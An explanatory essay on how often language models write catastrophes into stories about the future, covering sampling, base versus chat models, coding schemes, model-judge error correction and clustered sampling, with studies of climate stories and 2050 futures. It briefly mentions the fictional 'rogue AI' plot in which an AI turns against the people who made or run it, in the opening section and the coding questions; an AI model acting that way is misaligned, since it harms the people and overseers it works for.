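# Catastrophe in the stories language models write about the future

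## What counts as catastrophe framing, and how a language model continues a story

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The models that draft emails and computer code also write fiction. When a user supplies the opening of a story about the future, the model's continuation may contain a pandemic, a climate collapse, a war or a hostile artificial intelligence, and sometimes an invention then puts things right. No study appears to have measured exactly this tendency, so it remains unsettled how often this happens and how far it depends on the prompt or the model's training. The evidence comes from similar tasks and is mixed. Chatbots mostly describe hopeful futures and end their stories well, but threats that technology resolves are common on some subjects, and the rogue AI plot, in which an AI turns against the people who made or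 run it, is familiar.

An open-ended future narrative is a story or scenario set in the future in which the model chooses the events and ending. "Write a story set in 2080" is a prompt for one, but "Write a story in which an asteroid hits Lisbon" is not fully open-ended, because the prompt already specifies the asteroid strike. Catastrophe framing means making mass death, ruin or subjugation the central event of a story about the future, on which the rest of the plot depends.

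That definition requires harm on a "mass scale", whatever the story's mood. A story that is bleak throughout has only a dark tone if nothing much happens to the population at large. A cheerful story about a boy who smuggles his dog past the guards of a state that has locked up half its citizens is catastrophe framing, because subjugation counts as mass harm. A scientist who tells parliament that the ice sheet will collapse within ten years has given a warning, and the story contains no mass harm unless the collapse happens during it. The death of one astronaut is a personal tragedy. So is the death of an engineer killed by his ship's computer, although that story also has a rogue AI plot.

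If a user asks for a story about an asteroid strike, the strike reflects the request and is almost no evidence about the model. The line between requested and unrequested catastrophe is not sharp. A user who asks for a "dystopian" story has requested subjugation or something close to it, while one who mentions a sea wall has only hinted at catastrophe. Harm in the background of a story is also hard to classify. A story about a wedding may mention in passing a war that killed millions in the 2050s, in which case the model has added mass harm without framing the story around it. Anyone who counts such stories needs to say whether they are counting all stories that mention mass harm or only those framed around it.

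### Three questions about one story

"AI keeps writing about doom" could mean at least three things: that a catastrophe occurs in the story, that the story ends in it, or, as a complaint, that the resolution is usually a gadget. A model could put a plague into half of its stories and cure every one, and a reader who looked only at endings would think its fiction was optimistic. Over many stories, a catastrophe rate measures the first meaning and an unresolved rate measures the second. The third is measured by a remedy share, which is the fraction of stories with a catastrophe in which a technological remedy (an invention or technical system) ends or contains the harm.

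An invented example shows the difference. Neither the opening nor any of the continuations comes from a model. The opening is neutral apart from its date:

> Dorothy Haig unlocked the town library at nine on the first Monday of June 2080. Someone had left a delivery of chairs on the step.

Here are four ways to go on.

- A: They were for the readers, who had complained about the old ones for years. She had ordered thirty and thirty-one had come, so she spent the morning on the telephone to the supplier.
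- B: They were for the sick, who already filled the school and the church. The fever had killed a fifth of the county since Easter. By September Dorothy had stopped unlocking the doors, because nobody was left to come in.
- C: They were for the sick, who already filled the school and the church. The fever had killed a fifth of the county since Easter. In August a laboratory in Leeds built a filter that took the microbe out of the water, and by September Dorothy had her reading room back.
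- D: They were for the delegates. The war over the reservoirs had emptied most of the towns to the north and killed half the people in them. After nine days in the reading room the two sides signed a treaty that shared out the water, and the shelling stopped.

| Continuation | Does a catastrophe occur? | Does the story end in it? | What resolves it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes to a surplus chair, no to mass harm | No | Nothing to resolve |
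| B | Yes | Yes | Nothing does |
| C | Yes | No | An invention (technological remedy) |
| D | Yes | No | Political action |

Real stories are harder to classify than these. If the delegates in D had also agreed to build a desalination plant, the last column would be hard to fill in. One workable test is to remove the plant from the story and ask whether the war would go on. If the treaty alone would have stopped it, the remedy is political. If ending the war took both the treaty and the plant, the entry is "both".

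### How one opening leads to all four

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given everything so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software around it draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole continuation is therefore a product of many small steps:

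P(continuation | opening) = P(token 1 | opening) × P(token 2 | opening, token 1) × P(token 3 | opening, tokens 1 and 2) × …

Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, trace the idea of predicting the next word to Claude Shannon's 1948 work on the transmission of messages. The language models that followed estimated probabilities by counting. To judge how likely "Call me Ishmael" was, they counted how often "me" followed "Call" in a collection of text, and so on for each word. A neural network approximates such probabilities without keeping the counts, so it can handle sequences that never occurred in its training text and take into account far more than the last word or two.

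The number of plausible next words varies from one point in a story to another. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) gives two examples. If a short story opens with the word "In", a time, a place or almost anything else could follow. After "Abe would lead the way, followed by", in a story whose only other character is Bob, the next word is very probably "Bob".

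The story of Dorothy's chairs has an open point of this sort after "They were for the". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "readers" a probability of 60 per cent, "delegates" 30 and "sick" 10. One run in ten then goes towards the fever. A setting called temperature changes those odds by raising each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. At temperature 1 nothing changes. At 0.5 "sick" falls to about 2 per cent, and at 2 it rises to about 19. Another common setting, top-p, discards the least likely words. With a cut at 0.9, only "readers" and "delegates" remain, so the fever can never start at this point. These settings can therefore make a catastrophe rare or absent in the output even when the model gives it a noticeable probability. Their effect on whole plots is less clear, since Thennal D K and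 Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, found that changing the temperature did little to make models' stories less alike.

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a single word can change the course of a story, as in "Billy woke up in a hotel" against "Billy woke up in a spaceship". Bigelow and colleagues took a text written by GPT-3.5, now an old model, and went through it token by token. They swapped in each alternative that had at least a 5 per cent chance and let the model finish the text thirty times from each swap. In the story task, the model had to write a short story from a given first sentence and finish on one of two given endings. The likely ending changed abruptly in only two of thirty stories (7 per cent). Yet on average a story had only about a 27 per cent chance of reaching its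 end without drawing an alternative token that would have substantially shifted the likely ending. The two results are compatible because the first measure counts abrupt changes along the path the model took, while the second adds up the chances of leaving that path.

A small chance of catastrophe in each sentence adds up over a whole story. If that chance were 1 per cent (another invented figure) and independent for each sentence, a ten-sentence story would contain a catastrophe about 10 per cent of the time and a forty-sentence story about 33 per cent of the time. One model's futures could then look grimmer than another's only because its stories are longer.

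In a later experiment with far more samples, *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) found that the distribution of outcomes mostly stays flat or drifts slowly, with sharp changes at a few points. The experiment used multiple-choice questions and two small models, and did not test open-ended outcomes. Stories about the future may also have a few such points, such as where a fever either starts or does not, but this is an inference from these results.

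A story can have many possible continuations without a language model producing them equally often. Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, gave GPT-4 the first part of a very short story by Franz Kafka, in which a man who is lost asks a policeman the way, and collected 100 continuations at temperature 1. None resembled Kafka's own, in which the policeman tells the man to give it up and turns his back. The policeman told the man to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18, and 16 mentioned a bakery. *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025), however, reports that most models produced diverse continuations of a given story, with exceptions such as Gemini-3-flash, whose rate of early convergence was 70 per cent at the third paragraph.

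All this limits what anyone can learn from a single alarming story. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, listed outputs that are hard to predict, even for a fixed input, as a distinguishing feature of large models. Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Landscape*, measured something similar. They had six models plan a story by choosing 20 elements from a list of 200, and repeated each condition 160 times with temperature and top-p both at 1. Under the basic instruction, two runs of GPT-5 shared roughly nine of their 20 choices, and two runs of Alibaba's Qwen shared about three. The researchers also shuffled the list each time, so random sampling does not account for all of the variation.

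### Base models and chat models

A base model has been trained only to predict general text. If it is given Dorothy and the chairs, it continues the document, which might be a novel, a school exercise or a forum post. It has no built-in format for requests. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) reports a test in which 900 requests for stories and explanations were wrapped in an artificial instruction frame. Gemma-2-2B, a small base model from Google, still ran past its answer into a new, made-up turn of the frame 14.1 per cent of the time, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B did so 5.8 per cent of the time. A further 2.1 per cent of Gemma's outputs and 8.1 per cent of Llama's were loops, nearly empty or otherwise unusable. Thennal D K and Hatzel dropped the base model from their comparison because it did not write coherent stories or keep to the word limit.

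A chat model is a base model that has gone through post-training, which is all the training that follows learning to predict general text, including training on example answers and on ratings. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that the first stage teaches a model to simulate many different characters, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a short version for general readers, describes a dialogue script in which the user's request fills one turn and the model completes the Assistant's turn. If that is right, a base model continues Dorothy's morning as whichever author the opening suggests, while a chat model continues it as a helpful assistant who has agreed to write a story. This account is a hypothesis from a company that sells such assistants, and applying it to futures in fiction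 is an inference.

There is at least one direct sign that base models and chat models write differently. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four versions of the openly available model OLMo 32B continue stories by human writers, and used a classifier to label the main emotion of each sentence. For stories from *The New Yorker*, about 47 per cent of the base model's sentences were labelled as conflict, against 20 per cent in the human originals and 7.5 per cent after full post-training. The classifier measures emotion, so it can miss a catastrophe told in neutral prose, such as the fever in the library, which kills a fifth of a county. The base model also received only the story text, while the others received a chat format and an instruction, so the drop from the base model to the next version combines the effects of training and format.

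### Where the catastrophe might come from

Nobody has shown why a fever should turn up in Dorothy's library, but there are four obvious suspects.

The first is the training text, because a model that predicts text will tend to reproduce the plots that are common in it. Roland and So cite Alex Reisner's count in *The Atlantic*, according to which about a third of the roughly 170,000 books in the training set of Meta's LLaMA are fiction. The count does not cover how many of those are set in a ruined future. Text about AI is a special case, since experimenters have added and removed it on purpose.

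A story also needs conflict, and in a story about the future, a threat to everybody is the easiest kind to supply. Roland and So have some evidence about conflict, though not about mass death in particular. They trained two versions of BERT, an older Google model that fills in missing words, one on Wikipedia alone and one on Wikipedia and novels. Then they looked at the passages from other novels where the second version had improved most over the first. Nearly all of the fifty they examined held a turning point or a climax. But these novels were romances and thrillers, the examples included a clenched jaw at a hospital bedside, and the researchers acknowledge that they defined high stakes broadly.

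Cues in the prompt could also steer a story toward catastrophe, even a single word such as "survivors" or perhaps the date 2080. When Jung and colleagues told GPT-5 to plan as a hopeful writer or as a cynical one, its choices of story elements shifted in clearly different directions.

The last possible cause is training towards agreeable answers, which could favour stories that most raters find pleasant. Li and colleagues list raters' taste for conventional continuations as one possible reason for their result, but they did not test it. Such training probably has less effect on whether a catastrophe happens, such as the fever, than on whether it is resolved, as when the laboratory in Leeds finds the filter. If so, post-training could cut the unresolved rate while leaving the catastrophe rate about the same, and a study that looked only at endings would not show that catastrophes were still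 about as common.

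## How the tendency can be measured

To tell those two effects apart, a researcher has to record separately whether a catastrophe happens in a story and how the story ends. Such a study would have one model write many continuations of each of several neutral openings, label them using written rules, check the labels against human readers' judgments, and compare the results with a baseline. These pieces already exist in related work. All numbers in the example below are invented.

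### Drawing the stories

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide from Anthropic, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen set. Story openings can be treated the same way. A researcher who quickly writes ten openings samples mainly from their own habits. It is safer to build a long list, for instance by combining places, occupations and dates, and to have two people remove any opening that hints at disaster, such as one that mentions a sea wall. The study then draws at random from the openings that remain.

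The model version, instructions, temperature, top-p and length limit must also stay fixed. Setup mistakes are easy to make. Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Gets Named*, asked four models 120 shoppers' questions, such as who is the best estate agent in Warsaw, and had to collect 600 answers again because the first connection to OpenAI's model did not support the web search the study needed. For stories, the length limit is the setting most likely to cause errors, because a story cut off in the middle of a plague would count as unresolved when the model had only reached the limit.

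Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier results. If a single word decides whether a fever starts in a story, a fever that would start in 10 per cent of runs never starts at temperature 0, and one that would start in 60 per cent always does. This removes the variation between runs of the same opening but makes the openings differ more from one another, and in one of Miller's examples it triples the smallest variance that the test can reach.

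### The coding scheme and the three rates

Narrative theorists distinguish a story's fabula, the events in the order they occur, from its discourse, the way the text presents them. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) uses this distinction to sort research on language models and stories. Catastrophe belongs to the fabula, so a coder should ask what happened in the story and ignore how gloomy the prose is.

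A workable scheme has six questions:

1. Do the events include mass death, ruin or subjugation? Warnings, dreams and figures of speech do not count. The scheme needs a threshold, say a thousand people or a tenth of a town, and any threshold will be somewhat arbitrary.
2. Did the opening already contain that harm?
3. Would the plot still stand without it? If so, the harm is background. If not, the story is a case of catastrophe framing.
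4. At the last sentence, is the harm still under way, has it run its course with nothing to stop it, or has something ended or contained it?
5. If something ended it, was that an invention, political action, both or something else? Removing the invention from the story, as before, helps to decide.
6. Does an AI turn against the people who made or run it? Coders answer this for every story, including those without mass harm.

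Let N be the number of stories and C the number in which the model introduced mass harm that the opening did not contain. Of those C stories, U end with the harm under way or complete, and in T a technological remedy ends or contains it. Then:

catastrophe rate = C / N

unresolved rate = U / N

remedy share = T / C

For Dorothy's four continuations, the rates are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/3. The remedy share is the least reliable because it has a smaller denominator than the other two. If ten of 200 stories contain a catastrophe, the remedy share is calculated from only those ten. Entries marked "both" can also change it considerably, so a careful study would report it with and without them.

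### What each instrument picks up

Researchers have mostly measured stories in other ways, and several of those cannot produce these rates at all.

Of the available measures, sentiment curves take the least work. In *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 find the main character in a film synopsis and give three adjectives for that character's feelings at each sentence. A word list then supplied two scores between 0 and 1 for each adjective, one for how pleasant the feeling is and one for how intense. They plotted the scores as a curve from the beginning of the synopsis to the end, then averaged the curves of many synopses.

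A score of this kind can easily miss a catastrophe that ends well. Suppose story A, about the surplus chair, scores 0.5 for pleasantness in each of its four parts, while story C, with the fever and the filter, scores 0.5, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8. Both average 0.5, though C has the happier ending. The full curve for C would show a dip, but so would the curve for a story about a divorce followed by a good second marriage. Averaging curves across stories makes dips harder to see, because those that fall at different points partly cancel out. The curve also follows only one person, so it might not dip at all if Dorothy benefited from the fever.

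Researchers can use hand coding to answer any question they can write down. Tian and colleagues recruited 16 people with training in English or experience of analysing stories, and three of them read each of 440 synopses and assigned it one of seven story arcs. One arc, "Man in a Hole", starts high, falls into a crisis and finds a way out. The fever with its filter, the war that ends in a treaty, and a baker who loses her shop and gets it back all fit this arc. Counts of arcs therefore cannot be converted into a catastrophe rate or a remedy share, although the same readers could have coded both if asked. The main limit is labour, so the team had people code only the human synopses and those of a single model.

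Character networks record who appears with whom. In Nonaka and Perry (2025), *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures*, two characters have a tie if they occur in the same short stretch of text, about a hundredth of the story. A sentiment classifier labels the tie positive or negative based on those stretches. The method is fast enough for more than a thousand stories and shows how close-knit and friendly a cast is, but not what happens in the story or how it ends. The label also depends on the tone of the passages, so two doctors who joke their way through an epidemic get a positive tie, and two old friends who meet only in grim passages get a negative one. Nonaka and Perry also dropped every network with fewer than ten characters, which would exclude Dorothy's story.

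Counting words takes even less effort, but how well it works depends on the trait. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026) reports that in children's stories written by models, word-list scores correlated at 0.67 with human readings of communion (roughly, warmth towards others) but at only 0.04 with human readings of ability. It is unknown how closely scores from a list of disaster words would match human readings of catastrophe.

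That leaves the model judge, a language model that reads the story and answers the coder's questions. The most elaborate use of one so far is StoryScope. Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026), in *StoryScope*, took 10,272 published short stories, had a model infer a writing prompt from each, and gave the prompts to five other models. That made 61,608 stories, far too many to code by hand, so the team generated a questionnaire automatically:

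- For 100 of the prompts, GPT-5.1 turned all six versions of the story into structured forms that listed characters, events, causes, setting and so on. The names of the writers stayed hidden.
- The same model compared the six forms and proposed questions with fixed answers that would tell the writers apart.
- Three rounds of this gave 408 questions. Merging near-duplicates left 304.
- Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model, read every story in full and answered the questions, for about $1,600 in all, or less than three cents a story.

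In the team's side tests, the judge model answered 68 per cent of the questions when it received them all in one call, and 95 per cent when each group of related questions had a separate call. When GPT-5.1 compared the raw stories instead of the structured forms, only six of the twenty most informative questions stayed the same, and the new ones were largely about style.

StoryScope would not yield a catastrophe rate as it stands. None of the core questions that best separate human from machine stories is about mass harm. The nearest one is whether the main chain of events ends through outward action, through inner acceptance or not at all. More fundamentally, the procedure searches for differences between writers, so if people and all five models put plagues in their stories equally often, a question about plagues would probably never make the list. Measuring the catastrophe rate would require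 writing such a question in advance.

### How far to trust a model judge

The usual measure of agreement between coders is kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The correction matters for rare events because two coders who each label 90 per cent of stories "no catastrophe" at random will agree on 82 per cent of them on average.

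The evidence on narrative features is mixed. Russell and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.84 between their judge and two human coders, higher than the 0.74 between the coders themselves. That is encouraging, but the check covered 12 stories, and an average over many features does not show how accurate the judge is on any one of them. The judge also gave nearly the same answers when the team ran it five times, which shows that it is consistent but not that it is accurate.

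Other results are much weaker. In *Once Upon a Bias*, agreement between the model and human readers was only 0.18 to 0.36. The humans agreed well with each other on most of the traits they rated, with a coefficient of 0.76 to 0.80 on a related scale, so they could evidently do the task, and the low agreement is due to the model judge. *Spoiler Alert* (2026), where the task was to decide whether a predicted ending matched the real one, is harder to interpret. The judge's kappa with individual people was 0.26, but the people's kappa with each other was only 0.40. One suggested explanation is that the judge took endings too literally, rejecting near-matches over surface details when a person saw the same core event.

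*Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) compared three model judges with the median of three human ratings on looser qualities, such as whether a story is logical or complete. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had an average correlation of 0.44, about the same as a typical human rater's 0.40. The other two, smaller models built for evaluation, had correlations of 0.25 and 0.30.

Whether a story contains mass death is a fairly plain fact, but judges may still get it wrong. In *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025), two judges labelled 100 narratives on three points and were least accurate at naming the main character, at about 69 per cent. What ended the catastrophe looks harder to identify than the main character. Nobody seems to have tested a judge on either catastrophe question, so a study would need to check its judges' accuracy itself.

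If a researcher revises the judge's instructions until its verdicts fit a set of human-labelled stories, that set will overstate the judge's accuracy. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) avoids a version of this problem by using one set of human labels to validate the language model and a separate, previously unused set to test the classifier trained afterwards. Keeping only the verdicts in which the judge reports high confidence can also bias the results. Thennal D K and Hatzel found that their judge of story similarity agreed with people 92.8 per cent of the time when it reported the highest confidence, but they warn that such a cutoff would probably tilt the sample towards easy cases. In a study of catastrophe, it would presumably keep stories about asteroid strikes and exclude those that mention a catastrophe only in passing, such as a wedding story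 with a brief reference to a war.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

The invented study has 10 openings with 20 stories each. The judge flags 60 of the 200 stories, a raw catastrophe rate of 30 per cent. On a separate sample labelled by human coders, the judge flags 90 per cent of the stories that contain a catastrophe (its sensitivity) and passes 85 per cent of those that don't (its specificity).

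The flags are a mixture of real catastrophes and false alarms:

raw rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way.

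true rate = (raw rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.30 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.75 = 20%

If 40 of the 200 stories contain a catastrophe, the judge catches 36 of them and wrongly flags 24 of the other 160. The raw count is therefore 60, which is 50% more than the true count, even though the judge is right about 172 of the 200 stories. Its kappa is 0.63, close to the 0.62 that Tian and colleagues called substantial agreement among their trained readers.

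Lee and colleagues show that errors of this kind raise the raw rate when the true rate is low and lower it when the true rate is high. For the judge in the example, the two errors balance at a true rate of 60 per cent. Below that, the raw rate is too high. The judge would flag 15 per cent of stories even in a set with no catastrophes, so a reported rate of 15 per cent could be due entirely to the judge's errors.

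The false alarms also distort the remedy share. Suppose the judge flags 60 stories, 36 of them contain real catastrophes, and an invention resolves 30 of those. The remedy share is 83 per cent among the real catastrophes, but 50 per cent if all 60 flagged stories are counted. The simplest fix is to have a person confirm every flagged story before anyone asks how it was resolved.

All this depends on knowing the sensitivity and specificity, and measuring them takes a lot of reading when the event is rare. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, calculates that estimating a sensitivity of 90 per cent to within 5 points takes about 140 real positive cases. If one story in five has a catastrophe, people would have to read about 700 stories to find that many. Estimating it to within 10 points takes about 40 cases, or about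 200 stories.

Comparing two models is riskier than measuring one because the judge's error rates can differ between them. Estimating the rates on one model's stories and reusing them for the other's saves work, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can fail badly. The correction depends on sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, the denominator in the formula, which is 0.75 in the example. In a test on biology questions, one judge's value was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. With a gap this large, a shared correction could reverse the result and identify the wrong model as better with high confidence.

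The same thing could happen with stories. A second model might also have a true catastrophe rate of 20 per cent but write plainer prose, so that the judge mistakes fewer metaphors about the end of the world for actual catastrophes and the judge's specificity rises to 0.95. The raw rate would then be 22 per cent. Correcting it with the judge's error rates for the first model would give 9 per cent, so two models with the same true rate would appear to differ by about a factor of two.

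### Why 200 stories can count as 30

The 200 stories came from only ten openings, and stories from one opening resemble each other. If something in the library scene invites a fever, it does so in all twenty versions. The usual measure of this likeness is the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the total variation that lies between openings. With B stories per opening and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the estimated rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

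design effect = 1 + (B − 1) × ρ

With 20 stories per opening and a correlation of 0.3 between stories that share an opening, the variance of the estimated rate is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7 times what it would be if the stories were independent. The 200 stories therefore give as much information as about 30 independent ones (200 / 6.7), and the 95 per cent margin of error on the raw rate of 30 per cent grows from about 6 percentage points to about 16.

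These invented figures are realistic. Żatuchin's study of shoppers' questions also had 20 answers per prompt, five from each of four models. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258 and the design effect was 5.90, so 2,400 answers gave about as much information as 407 independent ones. Stories may cluster more or less than shopping recommendations do. Miller found that on one reading test, where many questions share a passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

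Writing more stories from the same openings barely helps. The table keeps the correlation at 0.3 and the raw rate at 30 per cent.

| Openings | Stories from each | Total stories | Worth this many independent stories | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 30 | 16 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 33 | 16 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 54 | 12 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 91 | 9 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 | 6 |

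Five times as many stories from the same ten openings add the equivalent of only three independent stories. This is because some of the uncertainty comes from which openings the researcher happened to draw, and only more openings reduce it. Extra stories from the same openings reduce only the random variation between runs. At this correlation, any number of stories from ten openings is equivalent to at most 10 / 0.3, or about 33, independent stories. Researchers still need a couple of stories per opening to estimate the correlation.

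Even the 16-point margin is too narrow, because Anglin recommends a further adjustment when there are few clusters. With ten openings, that adjustment widens the margin to about 19 points. Correcting for the judge's errors also widens it, since the formula divides by 0.75. Starting from 16 points, the corrected rate of 20 per cent has a margin of about 22 points, not counting uncertainty in the judge's sensitivity and specificity. So this study of 200 stories, with a respectable judge, could not rule out a true rate near zero.

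Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that whether a study needs the wider margin depends on how the researcher drew the sample. The adjustment is necessary if the ten openings stand for all neutral openings about the future. Most claims about what "AI" writes are general in this way. A researcher who only wants to know what a model does with these ten, perhaps because they are the built-in prompts of a writing app, does not need the adjustment.

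### Something to compare it with

A catastrophe rate of 20 per cent could be high or low, since human writers given the same openings might produce 10 per cent or 40. Another baseline is the same model with the date changed, so that Dorothy unlocks the library this year instead of in 2080. This would show whether the future setting causes the catastrophes. For either comparison, Miller advises using the same openings on both sides and taking the difference for each one. An opening that leads one writer to write about disaster will often lead the other to do so too, and the subtraction removes that shared part of the noise.

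A comparison of catastrophe rates should use stories of matched length, because a longer story has more room for a catastrophe. Russell and colleagues put a target length in every prompt, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still averaged 6,817 words while DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 2,946. To control for this, they repeated their main test on human and machine stories of matched length.

Their prompts, though, would not work as neutral openings, because each one came from a finished human story and kept some of its concrete details, including striking events. If the original story was about a plague, the prompt may well include the plague. In that case, five models that write about a plague are only following the prompt.

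## Studies of the futures that models describe

Even the words "climate change" in a prompt supply part of a catastrophe, and the study that bears most directly on technological remedies used those words. The prompts in two larger studies named no threat, so any threat in the stories came from the model. One study gave the model only the year 2050, and the other gave it only a nationality.

### Fourteen stories about climate change

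Sommer and von Querfurth (2024), in *In the end, the story of climate change was one of hope*, analysed stories that the free version of ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, wrote in March 2023. They used the prompt "Write a story on climate change" because it was close to what an ordinary user might type. They regenerated the answer 13 times, stopping when the stories no longer added anything new, and so collected 14 stories of about 380 words each.

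The prompt did not ask for fiction or give a date, yet all 14 stories begin "Once upon a time" and are about present-day global warming. They reach the future only towards the end, when the planet recovers.

The 14 stories have nearly the same plot. The planet starts out as something like the Garden of Eden, until humans burn fossil fuels and cut down the forests. Many people ignore or deny the subtle first signs of trouble, until heat waves, floods, droughts and extinctions make that impossible. Then citizens organise, governments act, people drive less, and renewable energy and other clean technologies bring emissions down. The planet "heals", and the story usually closes with a moral about working together. Thirteen of the stories end this way. In the other, people refuse to act and the warming continues, though a few keep fighting it.

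These may not be catastrophes in the sense used here. Floods and droughts that ruin millions would qualify, but a 380-word parable tends to be vague about how many people suffer. A coder would also have to decide whether the prompt had already supplied the harm. If every story counted as a catastrophe that the model had introduced, the unresolved rate would be 1 in 14, or 7 per cent. Even if the stories were independent draws, a sample this small would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from well under 1 per cent to about 34 per cent. Sommer and von Querfurth were looking for themes, not estimating a rate, so it was sensible to stop when nothing new turned up. The happy endings also depend on the neutral wording, since none of their test stories about a "climate catastrophe" ended happily.

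They were more interested in what the stories leave out. The stories attribute the warming to no one more specific than "humans" or "the people of the world", who become careless and selfish for no apparent reason. Oil companies, industrial farms and economic growth never come up. Future generations will suffer more than the present one, but the stories don't distinguish between rich and poor among the living. Specific groups appear only when the repairs begin: activists, companies, governments, charities and scientists.

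Sommer and von Querfurth classify the repairs using a scheme from Adloff and Neckel, who distinguish three ways a society might respond to ecological crisis. Modernization means cleaner technology within the existing economy. Transformation means a different kind of economy, perhaps one that gives up on growth. Control means emergency powers, with safe enclaves for a privileged few. All 14 stories follow modernization and none presents another option, so the researchers call them "de-politicized".

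Governments in these stories pass climate policies, and in one story citizens hold rallies and write to their elected officials. But the stories contain no disagreement. Nobody stands to lose from the new policies or argues about who should pay for them.

A story of 380 words has little room for a dispute over who pays, and the researchers accept that stories so short are bound to be abstract. In November 2023 they asked ChatGPT for "a story about climate justice" and got five stories averaging about 520 words. These stories did describe unequal suffering, including a wealthy elite in "climate-controlled luxury", but the plot stayed much the same. The extra 140 words may have helped. Still, the model could evidently write about inequality in a short story, though it did not do so when given the neutral prompt.

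These findings apply to ChatGPT in 2023. The researchers ran the original prompt again that November and saw no meaningful change, but that covers only eight months and one product. They say their method cannot explain why the model writes this story. They suspect that OpenAI filters the output, because the stories are so uniform and none of them promotes climate denial. This is a guess, since training text in which the scientific consensus dominates could have the same effect.

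### What 2050 looks like to three chatbots

*ChatGPT, describe the future in 2050* (Lantta, 2025), a master's thesis in the study of religion at the University of Turku, used prompts that specified a date but no subject. On a single day in January 2025, Lantta gave three prompts to ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek v3. The first prompt was "Describe a possible future in 2050", and the other two replaced "possible" with "probable" and "preferable". Each chatbot wrote 12 descriptions for each prompt, for a total of 108.

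Only 27 of the 108 answers are first answers. When Lantta put the same prompt to a fresh conversation each time, the futures were too similar, so each first answer was followed by three requests for "another" future. These requests probably affect the mood of the sample, because one way to make a future different from a hopeful one is to make it darker. Lantta quotes two fragments from futures that the chatbots presented as dystopian or undesirable, and both come from follow-up answers. This is weak evidence, because three quarters of the answers were follow-ups, but someone who asks only once may see even fewer dark futures than Lantta did.

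The descriptions contained few catastrophes. According to Lantta, the vast majority were very hopeful, "even excessively optimistic", whereas surveys find that young adults are pessimistic about the world's future. This is Lantta's overall judgement from reading the descriptions. The thesis gives no catastrophe rate because Lantta coded and counted only themes related to religion and worldview.

The small number of undesirable futures can't be used as a count of catastrophes. In one of Lantta's two fragments, people struggle to find meaning in a world shaped by artificial intelligence, which is sad but not mass harm. The other mentions "mass displacement", which might count as a catastrophe. One of DeepSeek's probable futures mentions "existential threats" only in passing, as a reason many people turn to spirituality. A coder looking for catastrophes would have to reread all 108 texts.

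The three prompt types did produce different futures. The table gives the number of descriptions, out of 36, in which Lantta found each theme.

| Theme | Possible | Probable | Preferable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical or human-centred technology ("digital humanism") | 26 | 31 | 30 |
| Purpose, personal growth, human connection ("secular humanism") | 21 | 18 | 30 |
| Enhanced bodies, very long lives, space colonies ("transhumanism") | 25 | 24 | 18 |
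| Mindfulness and holistic health ("holistic spirituality") | 14 | 11 | 23 |
| Harmony with nature ("ecospirituality") | 11 | 5 | 22 |
| Tradition, heritage and religion | 9 | 12 | 17 |

Harmony with nature shows the widest gap, with 22 preferable futures against 5 probable ones. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the answers come in groups of four from the same conversation. The fall in transhumanism from 24 to 18 could easily be noise. Preferable futures still contained a lot of technology, but Lantta found it more often in health care and the environment than in space colonies.

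Most of the undesirable futures were probable ones. Yet Lantta also judged that the probable futures might be the most optimistic about technology, so the word "probable" seems to have prompted both pessimism and optimism. Lantta suggests in the thesis that chatbots treat a probable future as a continuation of the present, including today's worries. This wording matters for measuring a catastrophe rate, because prompts that ask what 2050 "will probably" be like are likely to produce more ruined futures than prompts that ask what it could be like.

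Lantta was surprised to find conscious or superintelligent AI in only a very few descriptions, given how much people have written about it and how readily the chatbots described telepathy and settlements on Mars. An AI could go rogue without being superintelligent, but stories about rogue AI were presumably rare as well.

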